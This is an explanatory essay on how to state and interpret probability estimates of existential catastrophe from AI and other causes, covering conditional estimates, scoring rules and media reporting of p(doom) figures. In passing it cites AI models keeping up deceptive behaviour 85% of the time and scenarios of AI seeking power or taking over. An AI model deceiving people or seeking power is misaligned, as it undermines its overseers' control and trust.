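# Reporting existential-risk estimates that depend on unanswered empirical questions

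## What an existential-risk estimate says and what it depends on

An existential risk is the risk of an event that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. An existential-risk estimate is a probability that someone assigns to such an event, usually with a cause and a deadline, such as a 3% chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100. A *headline figure* is a single probability given as the whole estimate, with no conditions or range.

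Forecasters can't estimate the risk of human extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, so they reason from other beliefs about the world, many of which evidence has not yet settled. An *open question* here is an empirical question that bears on the risk and that later evidence could answer. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk work out why. They differed over how long AI will take to far outstrip humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing every living human would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

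For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for narrower questions than those. They interviewed 24 people and wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the interviews. One is whether pathogens capable of causing extinction will be feasible by 2030. Another is whether, by 2050, developers will have had to try to disable or destroy an AI system that had begun seeking power.

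### What counts as a catastrophe

A population threshold is the easiest definition to work with because forecasters know exactly what it covers. McCaslin and colleagues asked for the probability that the world's population falls below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. A population that small would amount to extinction for practical purposes.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks extinction is too narrow a notion to define existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern must be *premature* extinction. It also would not obviously be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* gave way to successors who were as intelligent and as capable of well-being. And some outcomes look about as bad as extinction even though people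 survive. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime could take permanent control of the whole world. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is locked into a terrible form. Greaves finds no uniform usage among people who write about existential risk, so two forecasters can use the same phrase to mean different events.

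The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise defined existential catastrophe as extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Collapse meant that, starting before 2100, either world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. These thresholds make "unrecoverable" exact, but nobody alive in 2100 could check whether the condition had been met. They also exclude most of what Ord means by dystopia. For example, a permanent world dictatorship over eight billion miserable people would not count, because its GDP and population would be well above the thresholds.

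These choices change the estimates considerably. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with outstanding accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) debated threats to humanity for four months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before then. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Losing a tenth of humanity isn't an existential catastrophe on any of the definitions above, but a news story could easily call either event an "AI catastrophe", and anyone who confused the two would be off by a factor of four to six.

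By the end of the Institute's own exercise, the participants who were worried about AI gave a median of 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years (extinction, a halving of the population, or a steep fall in human well-being), the two groups gave 40% and 30%. The second question covers both more outcomes and a longer period, so the figures don't show how much of the convergence comes from the broader definition alone. The deadline clearly matters, because the worried group expected most of the bad outcomes to come before 2100, while the skeptics spread them over the whole millennium.

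### Credence and the rule of total probability

The 3% and the 20% are *credences*, not measured frequencies. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual requirements on credences. If exactly one of a set of possibilities must hold, a person's credences in them should not be negative and should sum to 1. The credence in any broader claim should equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true.

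The traditional defence of these requirements is about betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and will pay a matching price for bets. They pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out. They have spent $105 to win $100, and they lose $5 whatever happens. (Plenty of people dislike betting and would refuse both tickets, so philosophers argue about how much the example proves. Few of them think the pair of credences is fine.)

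A *conditional* probability is a credence on the supposition that something else is true. A forecaster can ask how likely catastrophe would be supposing that some open question comes out a certain way, without believing that it will. The probability of catastrophe on such a supposition is a *conditional estimate*. The standard formula, for any answer with a probability above zero, is:

P(X given answer) = P(X and answer) ÷ P(answer)

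Now let X be catastrophe, and let an open question have several possible answers, of which exactly one is true. If catastrophe happens, it happens along with one of them. So P(X) is the sum, over all the answers, of P(X and answer). Rearranging the formula above turns each of those terms into a product, and the result is the rule of total probability:

P(X) = sum of P(X given answer) × P(answer)

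A person's overall probability of catastrophe is the average of their estimates conditional on each possible answer to an open empirical question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example with realistic numbers. A worried forecaster estimates the risk at 25% and names a *crux*, an open question whose answer would substantially change the estimate. The forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer is yes, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it is no, which would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). A skeptic who estimates the risk at 1% could also have a crux with a 20% chance of a yes. If yes would raise the skeptic's estimate to 3.37% and no would lower it to 0.41%, the weighted average is again the original 1%.

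A forecaster's current estimate should be the average of the estimates they would give after learning each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If one answer would raise the estimate, another must lower it. A forecaster who says "10%, and every possible answer would push me higher" has therefore made a mistake.

### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing being estimated, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge about it. Most real cases involve both.

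In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) describes someone about to roll a six-sided die who has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but what is on the other three sides is already fixed, and the person is uncertain about it only because they haven't looked. Looking would remove that ignorance and leave the roll as random as before.

The true chance of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on how many of the hidden sides have stars. A person who guesses that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones will expect one more star and put the probability at 1/3. That figure is an average over four possible dice. (If each hidden side independently has a one-in-three probability of a star, the weights are 8/27, 12/27, 6/27 and 1/27, and the weighted average is 1/3.) Someone who had inspected all six sides and counted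 two stars would also say 1/3. Looking at the hidden sides could change the first person's estimate, but the second person has already seen them.

People disagree about whether probability is the right tool for the die's hidden sides. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, see no special difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the physical chance that a carbon-14 atom decays within 20 years. A person who doesn't know that chance can assign degrees of belief to all its possible values. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks probability is excellent for the roll but poorly suited to the unseen marks.

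Most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe seems to come from missing knowledge rather than chance. Cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, but existential risks have no such record. Lohn cites a finding that AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and that measured rate can be treated as a chance. But an estimate of catastrophe depends on when a model would start deceiving people and how society would react, and experts don't know either.

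### Two forecasters who both say 10%

*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. How hard this will be for very advanced systems is an open question. Suppose for simplicity that the answer is either easy, moderate or hard.

Forecaster A thinks alignment is probably easy but isn't sure, and thinks the danger depends heavily on whether it is. Forecaster B thinks the danger is the same either way. B might believe, for instance, that the threat comes from people deliberately using obedient AI systems to do terrible things, which better alignment wouldn't help much to prevent. All the numbers here are invented.

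| If alignment is... | A's weight | A's risk | Weight × risk | B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.6 | 1% | 0.6% | 10% |
| moderate | 0.3 | 10% | 3.0% | 10% |
| hard | 0.1 | 64% | 6.4% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | | **10%** | **10%** |

The table omits B's weights because any weighted average of 10%, 10% and 10% is 10%. B may know as little as A about how hard alignment is, but B thinks the difficulty doesn't affect the risk.

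A could split each of the three conditional estimates again by the same rule. The 64%, for example, presumably depends on further open questions, such as whether governments would notice the problem in time. At some point A would run out of questions that anyone could answer in advance, and the remaining uncertainty would be like that of the die roll. It is hard to say where that point is.

If asked today for the probability of an AI catastrophe, A and B can both truthfully say "10%". If good evidence about alignment then arrives, A's estimate will fall to 1%, stay at 10% or rise to 64%, depending on what the evidence shows, while B's will stay at 10% regardless.

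People who work on these estimates have defended five ways for A to report the risk. A could give one number, 10%, which is A's credence in catastrophe given everything A believes. A could give the conditional estimates, 1% if alignment is easy, 10% if it is moderate and 64% if it is hard, and let readers apply their own views about which is true. A could give a *mixture*, the same three estimates together with the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, from which readers can calculate the 10%. A could give a range, such as "between 1% and 64%". Or A could give no number and describe in words what the danger is and what nobody yet knows about it.

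## The case for reporting one probability

People who defend headline figures know that forecasters A and B reached their 10% from different beliefs. They argue that a decision-maker often has no use for the difference, and that anyone can score a single number, compare it with others and check it for mistakes. Their most rigorous argument is about betting.

### Why A and B should accept the same bet

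Suppose someone offers A and B an $8 ticket that pays $100 if the AI catastrophe happens and nothing otherwise, and they must decide now whether to buy it. Nobody would be around to collect the $100, which matters a lot for scoring forecasts but not for this argument.

A can work out what the ticket is worth under each answer about alignment. If alignment is easy, the chance of a payout is 1%, so the ticket is worth $1 on average and A loses $7 by paying $8 for it. If alignment is moderate, A gains $2, and if it is hard, A gains $56. Weighted by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these come to −$4.20, $0.60 and $5.60, which add up to an expected gain of $2. B takes 10% of $100, subtracts $8 and also gets $2. At a price of $12, both would expect to lose $2. Each should pay at most $10.

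Both forecasters are taking the same gamble. The ticket pays $100 or nothing, so each ends up either $92 ahead or $8 behind, and both put the chance of being $92 ahead at 10%. A's expected result runs from a loss of $7 to a gain of $56, but that doesn't make A's gamble bigger, because A can't end up with any amount in that range. Even somebody who hates risk has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

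The same reasoning covers choices in general. Decision theorists usually assume that a rational person gives each outcome a number for how good it would be, its *utility*, and picks the act with the highest expected utility, meaning the average utility weighted by probability. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, applied this to a person who is unsure which of several sets of probabilities is correct. With the possible answers to an open question in place of those sets, the calculation begins like this:

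EU(act) = sum over answers of P(answer) × [sum over outcomes of P(outcome given answer) × U(act, outcome)]

The utility here depends on the act and the outcome but not on the answer, so the order of the two sums makes no difference:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of [sum over answers of P(answer) × P(outcome given answer)] × U(act, outcome)

By the rule of total probability, the part in square brackets equals P(outcome). For both A and B, that is 0.10 for catastrophe and 0.90 for no catastrophe. A's weights and conditional estimates affect the decision only through the weighted average they produce.

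Kyburg adds that people whose overall probability didn't match this average would have to bet against themselves. If A keeps the same weights and conditional estimates but announces 20%, A should be willing to pay $20 for the $100 ticket. A should also be willing to sell three narrower tickets for $0.60, $3 and $6.40, a total of $10. These pay $100 if catastrophe happens and alignment turns out to be easy, moderate or hard, respectively. If catastrophe happens, A collects $100 on the first ticket and pays out $100 on one of the others. If it doesn't, no ticket pays, so A loses $10 in both cases.

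In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl (2013) considers a coin made by a crooked gambler. There is an 80% chance that it is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. Someone who has to bet on the next toss can only take the average, 50%, and bet as they would on an ordinary coin. Pearl limits this claim to a bet on a single event. The suspect coin has a 25.2% chance of landing heads twice in a row, against 25% for an ordinary coin, because the first toss gives a little information about the second. This particular complication doesn't arise for human extinction, which can happen only once.

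A government choosing between policies needs more than one figure, because it wants to know how each policy would change the risk, but the argument still yields one number per policy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose asking forecasters for the probability of a disaster as things stand, and then for its probability if a policy took effect immediately. The difference is the forecaster's estimate of what the policy would achieve. They specify "immediately" because governments are more likely to impose a mask mandate when an epidemic is bad. A forecaster asked only about a future with a mandate might therefore picture a worse epidemic and predict more deaths, even while believing that masks save lives.

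### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters who give a probability can find out later how well they did. A common measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report has no effect on the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. The logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, is proper too. Somebody who believes 10% should expect the following:

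| Report | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | **0.090** | **0.325** |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.441 |

The plain distance between forecast and outcome isn't a proper score, though it looks simpler. Someone who believes 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying so and only 0.10 for saying 0%. The two proper rules differ mostly in how they penalize extreme confidence. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which seems about right when the event is a disaster.

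Neither formula can score a range such as "between 1% and 64%" or a paragraph of description until the forecaster picks a single number.

Scores also give some reason to think that stated probabilities are informative. Karnofsky, in *Bayesian Mindset*, reports that most people start out badly overconfident but can learn fairly quickly to be *calibrated*, so that things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. The blogger Scott Alexander (2024) makes a stronger claim in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, citing research on superforecasters in which even the last digit was informative, with events they put at 23% happening closer to 23% of the time than 20%.

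None of this works directly for extinction. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts or pay the winners. If it survives, nobody can score them until the deadline has passed, and for a question about 2100, many of today's forecasters will be dead by then.

A forecaster who will be scored only if humanity survives also loses the incentive to be honest. If they believe the probability of catastrophe is q and report p, their expected Brier score is (1 − q)p², because the term for catastrophe has dropped out. This is smallest at p = 0 whatever the value of q, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would report no risk.

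Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. One response is to score people on questions that do resolve and hope that their skill carries over to forecasts about extinction.

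Another method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues designed for questions that will never resolve. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and split them into two groups. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group, and closer predictions earn bigger prizes.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could all settle on a lazy answer. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero and win. But if one of them always does the research, the other two know that someone will, and everyone expects serious research to lead to the same answer, the other two can win only by doing the research too. Forecasters might also withhold information if they doubt that the other group has it. Large teams reduce that problem. If each of 50 people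 has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

In a randomised experiment on questions that resolved, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as forecasters under a proper scoring rule, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that people make a real effort when they are scored against their peers, but it is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because two groups could share the same mistake and no outcome would ever expose it.

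### Comparing risks

Numbers are also easier to compare than words. Alexander points out that people are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy, though reaching Pluto would take a great deal of luck and reaching Andromeda would take new physics. Experts could invent more phrases to separate the two cases, but they would have to make sure that everyone understood those phrases in the same way, as people already do with percentages.

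Ord's *The Precipice* has a table of his personal estimates of the chance that various things will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. These are some of its rows:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
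| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord doesn't claim much precision for these. He says that they show the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. (The two statements amount to nearly the same thing. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between one power of ten and the next is a factor of about 3.16.)

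Ord's table is useful even to people who doubt it, because they can see where they disagree. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a researcher who posts as MichaelA was surprised that Ord put the risk from "other environmental damage" level with nuclear war and ten times as high as natural pandemics. The category covers things like overpopulation and biodiversity loss. MichaelA suspected that the figure was too high, though he admitted he had no real argument. If Ord had only described all three dangers as "serious but unlikely", readers could not have seen how he ranked them.

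MichaelA also noticed the row for other risks of human origin, which covers five things: dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. If the five together come to 1 in 50, at least one must have a probability of 1 in 250 or higher, which is four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. But the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours was recommending work on nuclear security and climate change and listed none of the five as priorities. MichaelA asked whether it should write about some of them. A reader who thinks Ord's ratios are right can ask that question without putting much trust in any single estimate.

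People can compare existential risks with everyday ones in the same way. *Pascal's mugging* is the worry that anyone can justify anything by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. Lewis replies in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, so a danger at least that probable shouldn't raise the worry. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise put existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12%, which is 1,200 times that threshold. Someone can still think the risk is too small to spend much on, but can't dismiss it as too improbable to consider.

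### Events that happen only once

A common objection is that probabilities apply only to events that happen repeatedly. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI catastrophe has no *reference class*, meaning a set of past cases from which to estimate its probability.

Alexander answers with an example of three coins. The first is fair. The second is biased, but nobody knows which way. The third may not be a coin. It could be a roulette wheel or an election, with one set of results labelled "heads" at random. The probability of heads is 50% in every case, although a person knows a lot about the first and almost nothing about the third. Alexander thinks this is fine, because a probability is meant to describe the balance between outcomes, not how much someone knows. He would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, and also if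 asked whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and none support the second, but anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask him separately.

Alexander agrees that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than their probabilities about a Mars landing. But nobody starts from complete ignorance. Most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason to give a low probability, but AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, which is a reason to raise it. A person who weighs such reasons arrives at some degree of belief, and a number tells others what it is. This is a good defence of having a credence about a one-off event, but it does less to show that the credence is accurate, since Alexander's evidence of accuracy comes from questions whose answers became known.

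### The number hidden in a decision

Someone who declines to give a probability still has to act. Karnofsky considers travel insurance that costs $10 and refunds a $500 airfare. He puts the chance of using it at 1%, so the insurance is worth $5 and he shouldn't buy it. The break-even chance is 2%. A traveller who buys the insurance purely to save money, without thinking about probabilities, has acted as though the chance were at least 2%. A government that lets a risky physics experiment go ahead has acted as though the danger were below some level. Others can't dispute that level unless the government states it.

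The theory behind this is a family of theorems showing, roughly, that people either choose as if they had probabilities and utilities and were maximising expected utility, or make choices with some flaw, such as picking tea over coffee but switching to coffee when juice is also offered. Karnofsky notes that the theorems don't require anyone to write numbers down, and he thinks that real people make the flawed kind of choice all the time. A real committee's decisions may therefore be inconsistent and imply no single probability, though writing one down would at least help the committee notice the inconsistency.

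To estimate a probability, Karnofsky imagines a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. For fully self-driving cars on sale by 2030, he would never pay $80 for the ticket or sell it for $20. His probability is therefore between 20% and 80%, and he takes 50% as a starting point that research could improve.

These arguments came up again when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked people to stop trading their "p(doom)", slang for a personal probability of AI catastrophe. Several people disagreed in the replies to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One thought it would be "crazy to never give bottom-line estimates" of the chance of an AI takeover when discussing that risk. Another had never seen a full argument that numbers make thinking harder, and thought that clarity and being able to check several numbers against each other outweighed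 the drawbacks. Someone also argued that anyone working to prevent a takeover should have a good enough model of the situation to give a rough prediction.

People can support reporting a single overall probability without thinking it is the most useful figure. The replies also include the view that the numbers most worth discussing are mostly conditional estimates, which assume particular facts about misalignment and particular actions to reduce the risk.

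### When the average is enough

The betting argument assumes that the forecaster can learn nothing more about the open question before acting. Kyburg's calculation evaluates the same act under every possible answer, because the person has to choose without knowing which answer is true. A person who could find out first might choose a different act for each answer, and then the average alone wouldn't determine what to do.

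Pearl discusses a patient who arrives at a specialist clinic where 10% of the people referred have gastric cancer. The doctor may be unwilling to decide on an endoscopy yet, because many questions remain to be asked. After asking them, the doctor may still put the chance of cancer at 10%, but may now reasonably go ahead with the endoscopy because no further question would change that figure much.

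Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer any questions. The refusal doesn't make the doctor any more confident in the 10%. But if the patient's answers were the only further evidence available, the doctor would have to base the decision on the 10% alone.

If A and B have to decide now, both should refuse the $100 ticket at $12. If they could first learn how hard alignment is, A would buy the ticket on hearing "hard", but B would still refuse.

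## What a single figure leaves out

The argument from the $100 ticket assumes that A and B are betting on the same event. People who give headline figures in public often have different events in mind. In September 2026 several people and surveys gave figures of about 10% for a risk from AI, but the figures differed in the outcome, the deadline and the assumptions.

### Which event

Evan Hubinger leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. When his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that 10% didn't seem unreasonable. A survey of AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts also had a median of 10%, but its question covered the permanent disempowerment of humanity as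 well as extinction, and had no deadline.

The Indian broadcaster NDTV, in *Will AI End Humanity?*, set Hinton's figure beside another 10%, from a panel of more than 270 experts in a study at MIT. NDTV described the catastrophe in the panel's estimate as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. According to the Australian magazine IDM, in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the definition also included civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 separately for 24 kinds of risk, and 18 of those estimates were above 10%. The chance that at least one of the 18 risks causes a catastrophe must be at least as high as the highest estimate.

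Headlines also conflate different events. In an article headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People could permanently lose control of AI without going extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even if an AI-driven process wrecked the world's institutions, it would need some additional mechanism to kill all the survivors, because people live in so many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees.

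One person can give very different numbers for doom, extinction and AI takeover. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* had seen people put "doom" at about 45%, extinction at 20% and an AI takeover at 50%. These figures are consistent if the person sees at least a 25% chance of a doom that humans survive and at least a 5% chance of a takeover that they don't regard as doom. But somebody who hears only "45%" will probably take it for the chance of extinction.

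*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven well-known people, from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Christiano's estimate is 46% and Hinton's is 10–20%, but without knowing which event each of them had in mind, a reader can't tell how much they disagree.

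### Deadlines and conditions

Hubinger gave a deadline of ten years. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported this correctly in its body, but the summary at the top changed the deadline to "this decade", which has only about four years left, and attributed the estimate to "researchers" in the plural. The headline also dropped "more than" from "more than 10%", a phrase that would be true even if the risk were 90%. *'AI could kill all humans'* (Financial Express) kept the further qualifications that Hubinger was giving his own view rather than Anthropic's and that he later said the risk from today's models remained low.

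*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) puts two higher estimates next to Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none |
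| Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none |
| Irving | about 50% | human extinction | none | none |
| Williams | 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| MIT panel | over 10% for each of 18 risks | a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | no additional safeguards |
| Median AI researcher | 10% | extinction or similar disempowerment | none | none |

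Williams might not be gloomier than Irving, though he sounds it. Suppose Williams thought that regulation or a slowdown had a 60% chance of happening and would cut the risk from 70% to 10%. (The 60% and 10% are invented.) His overall estimate would then be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%.

Deadlines matter partly because an AI system can't kill anyone before somebody builds it. A forecaster might think that superhuman AI would have a 25% chance of wiping out humanity, and that it would do so quickly if at all. If the forecaster also thinks developers have a 40% chance of building it by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100, they could honestly give their p(doom) as 10% by 2050, 22.5% by 2100, or 25% if anyone builds it.

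A commenter on *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)" for most people* suggests splitting p(doom) into the probability that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as capable as a person in all areas) and the probability of doom if they do. Another complains that p(doom) isn't conditional on anything people do about the risk, which makes it sound as unchangeable as a constant of physics.

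By the rule of total probability, a coherent headline figure averages over everything people might do in response. This makes it less useful to some readers. For example, a government deciding whether to regulate AI can learn little from a figure that already includes the forecaster's guess about what that government will decide.

The post that started the LessWrong discussion recommends at least separating the overall probability of doom from the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon, with present techniques and under present conditions. One commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, because the techniques will have changed by then. The conditional figure could therefore be much too high as a forecast, and people would quote it as one anyway.

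### The same number from different views

A and B both put the risk at 10%, but only A thinks it depends on how hard alignment is. Even if both estimates specified the same event, deadline and policy, the figure wouldn't show this difference. A participant in the LessWrong discussion compares them to two party guests who each have a list of numbers in mind and tell each other only the average. Both say "seven" and conclude that they agree, though their lists may have no numbers in common. Before speaking, they were at least aware that they didn't know what was on each other's lists.

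The same participant thinks numbers are more useful in ordinary data science, where two analysts working on the same question usually have similar models. If their answers match, they probably do agree, and if not, they know where to look for the reason. People who forecast AI catastrophe have no standard model.

Agreement on a number can also come from copying. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When AI Impacts asked 1,321 human researchers in 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks it plausible that the models were averaging what humans had written. If so, their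 agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence, and people who consult chatbots may wrongly infer a consensus.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI at parties, only for them to start trading p(doom) instead. He has five objections to it:

1. People should want to know the risk given some course of action, and p(doom) doesn't specify one.
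2. People with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen.
3. The numbers are rough log-odds, and people may do violence to their own minds by forcing their intuitions into that form. Yudkowsky avoids doing it himself.
4. Most people have had no training in calibration or prediction markets, so they can't express such a number meaningfully, and others demand it anyway.
5. The number has the social role of an astrological sign, which doesn't help anyone think calmly about the underlying factual questions.

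The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. Someone who can't pin down the odds more closely than a factor of three in either direction could as easily say 4% or 25%, but a reader who sees only "10%" can't tell that. In the interview in which Hinton endorsed 10%, he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* in International Business Times.

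Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, observes that the numbers "sounded precise" but the details of how software would kill 8.3 billion people were sparse. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims need to be falsifiable. Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% is hard to falsify. If everybody is alive in 2036, that won't refute it, because the estimate already implied that survival was much more likely.

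The evidence about social use is plentiful but mostly anecdotal. Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer his number because he wasn't particularly confident in it and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". A LessWrong user has noticed that people with a high p(doom) tend to recommend ignoring people with a low one, and vice versa. Another leaves numbers out of posts because about half the comments would be about the number. *There's a new chart template* includes a complaint that some people use a high figure to show that they belong, and mentions a joke that a low one could now get you banned from the effective altruists' "cuddle pile".

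Training could make people better calibrated, and better norms might stop them from using the number as a badge. The objections about policies and models are harder to answer, because they apply even to a perfectly calibrated forecaster who doesn't use the number that way.

### A question about policy instead

Yudkowsky suggests that people ask each other, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" "Nothing" is an acceptable answer. Someone who gives that answer and someone who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI will see at once that they disagree and have something specific to argue about.

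One LessWrong participant asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, since it could be a UN treaty, a rule from American regulators, or a plan that occurs to the people who run the leading laboratories. The same person asked why the answer should be a single policy when several inadequate ones might be enough together. Somebody replied that "do X and do Y" is a policy too, which seems right. The word "necessary" is a bigger problem, because if a person thinks that any of thirteen policies would work, then none of them is necessary. Another participant preferred to ask only for a minimal *sufficient* policy.

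The question also treats extinction as something that a policy either prevents or doesn't. Real policies make it more or less likely, and Yudkowsky doesn't specify whether "prevent" means getting the risk down to 10%, 1% or zero. A defender of the question thought this was pedantic, because nobody who is asked how to fix a door replies with the probability that a new hinge will work. But the effects of a policy are much harder to predict than those of a new hinge. One critic imagined asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years, and said it would be better to ask which policies best support peace, and how.

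One participant did try to answer. This person believed that nobody can robustly align a superintelligence, and so wanted a permanent global halt under a treaty between the United States and China, provided that AGI would need far more computing power than today's systems. If a training run costing less than $50 million could produce AGI, the participant thought perhaps no policy would be enough. Like a p(doom), this answer depended on an open question, but readers could see that the question was how much computing power AGI would need.

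### Different wordings, different answers

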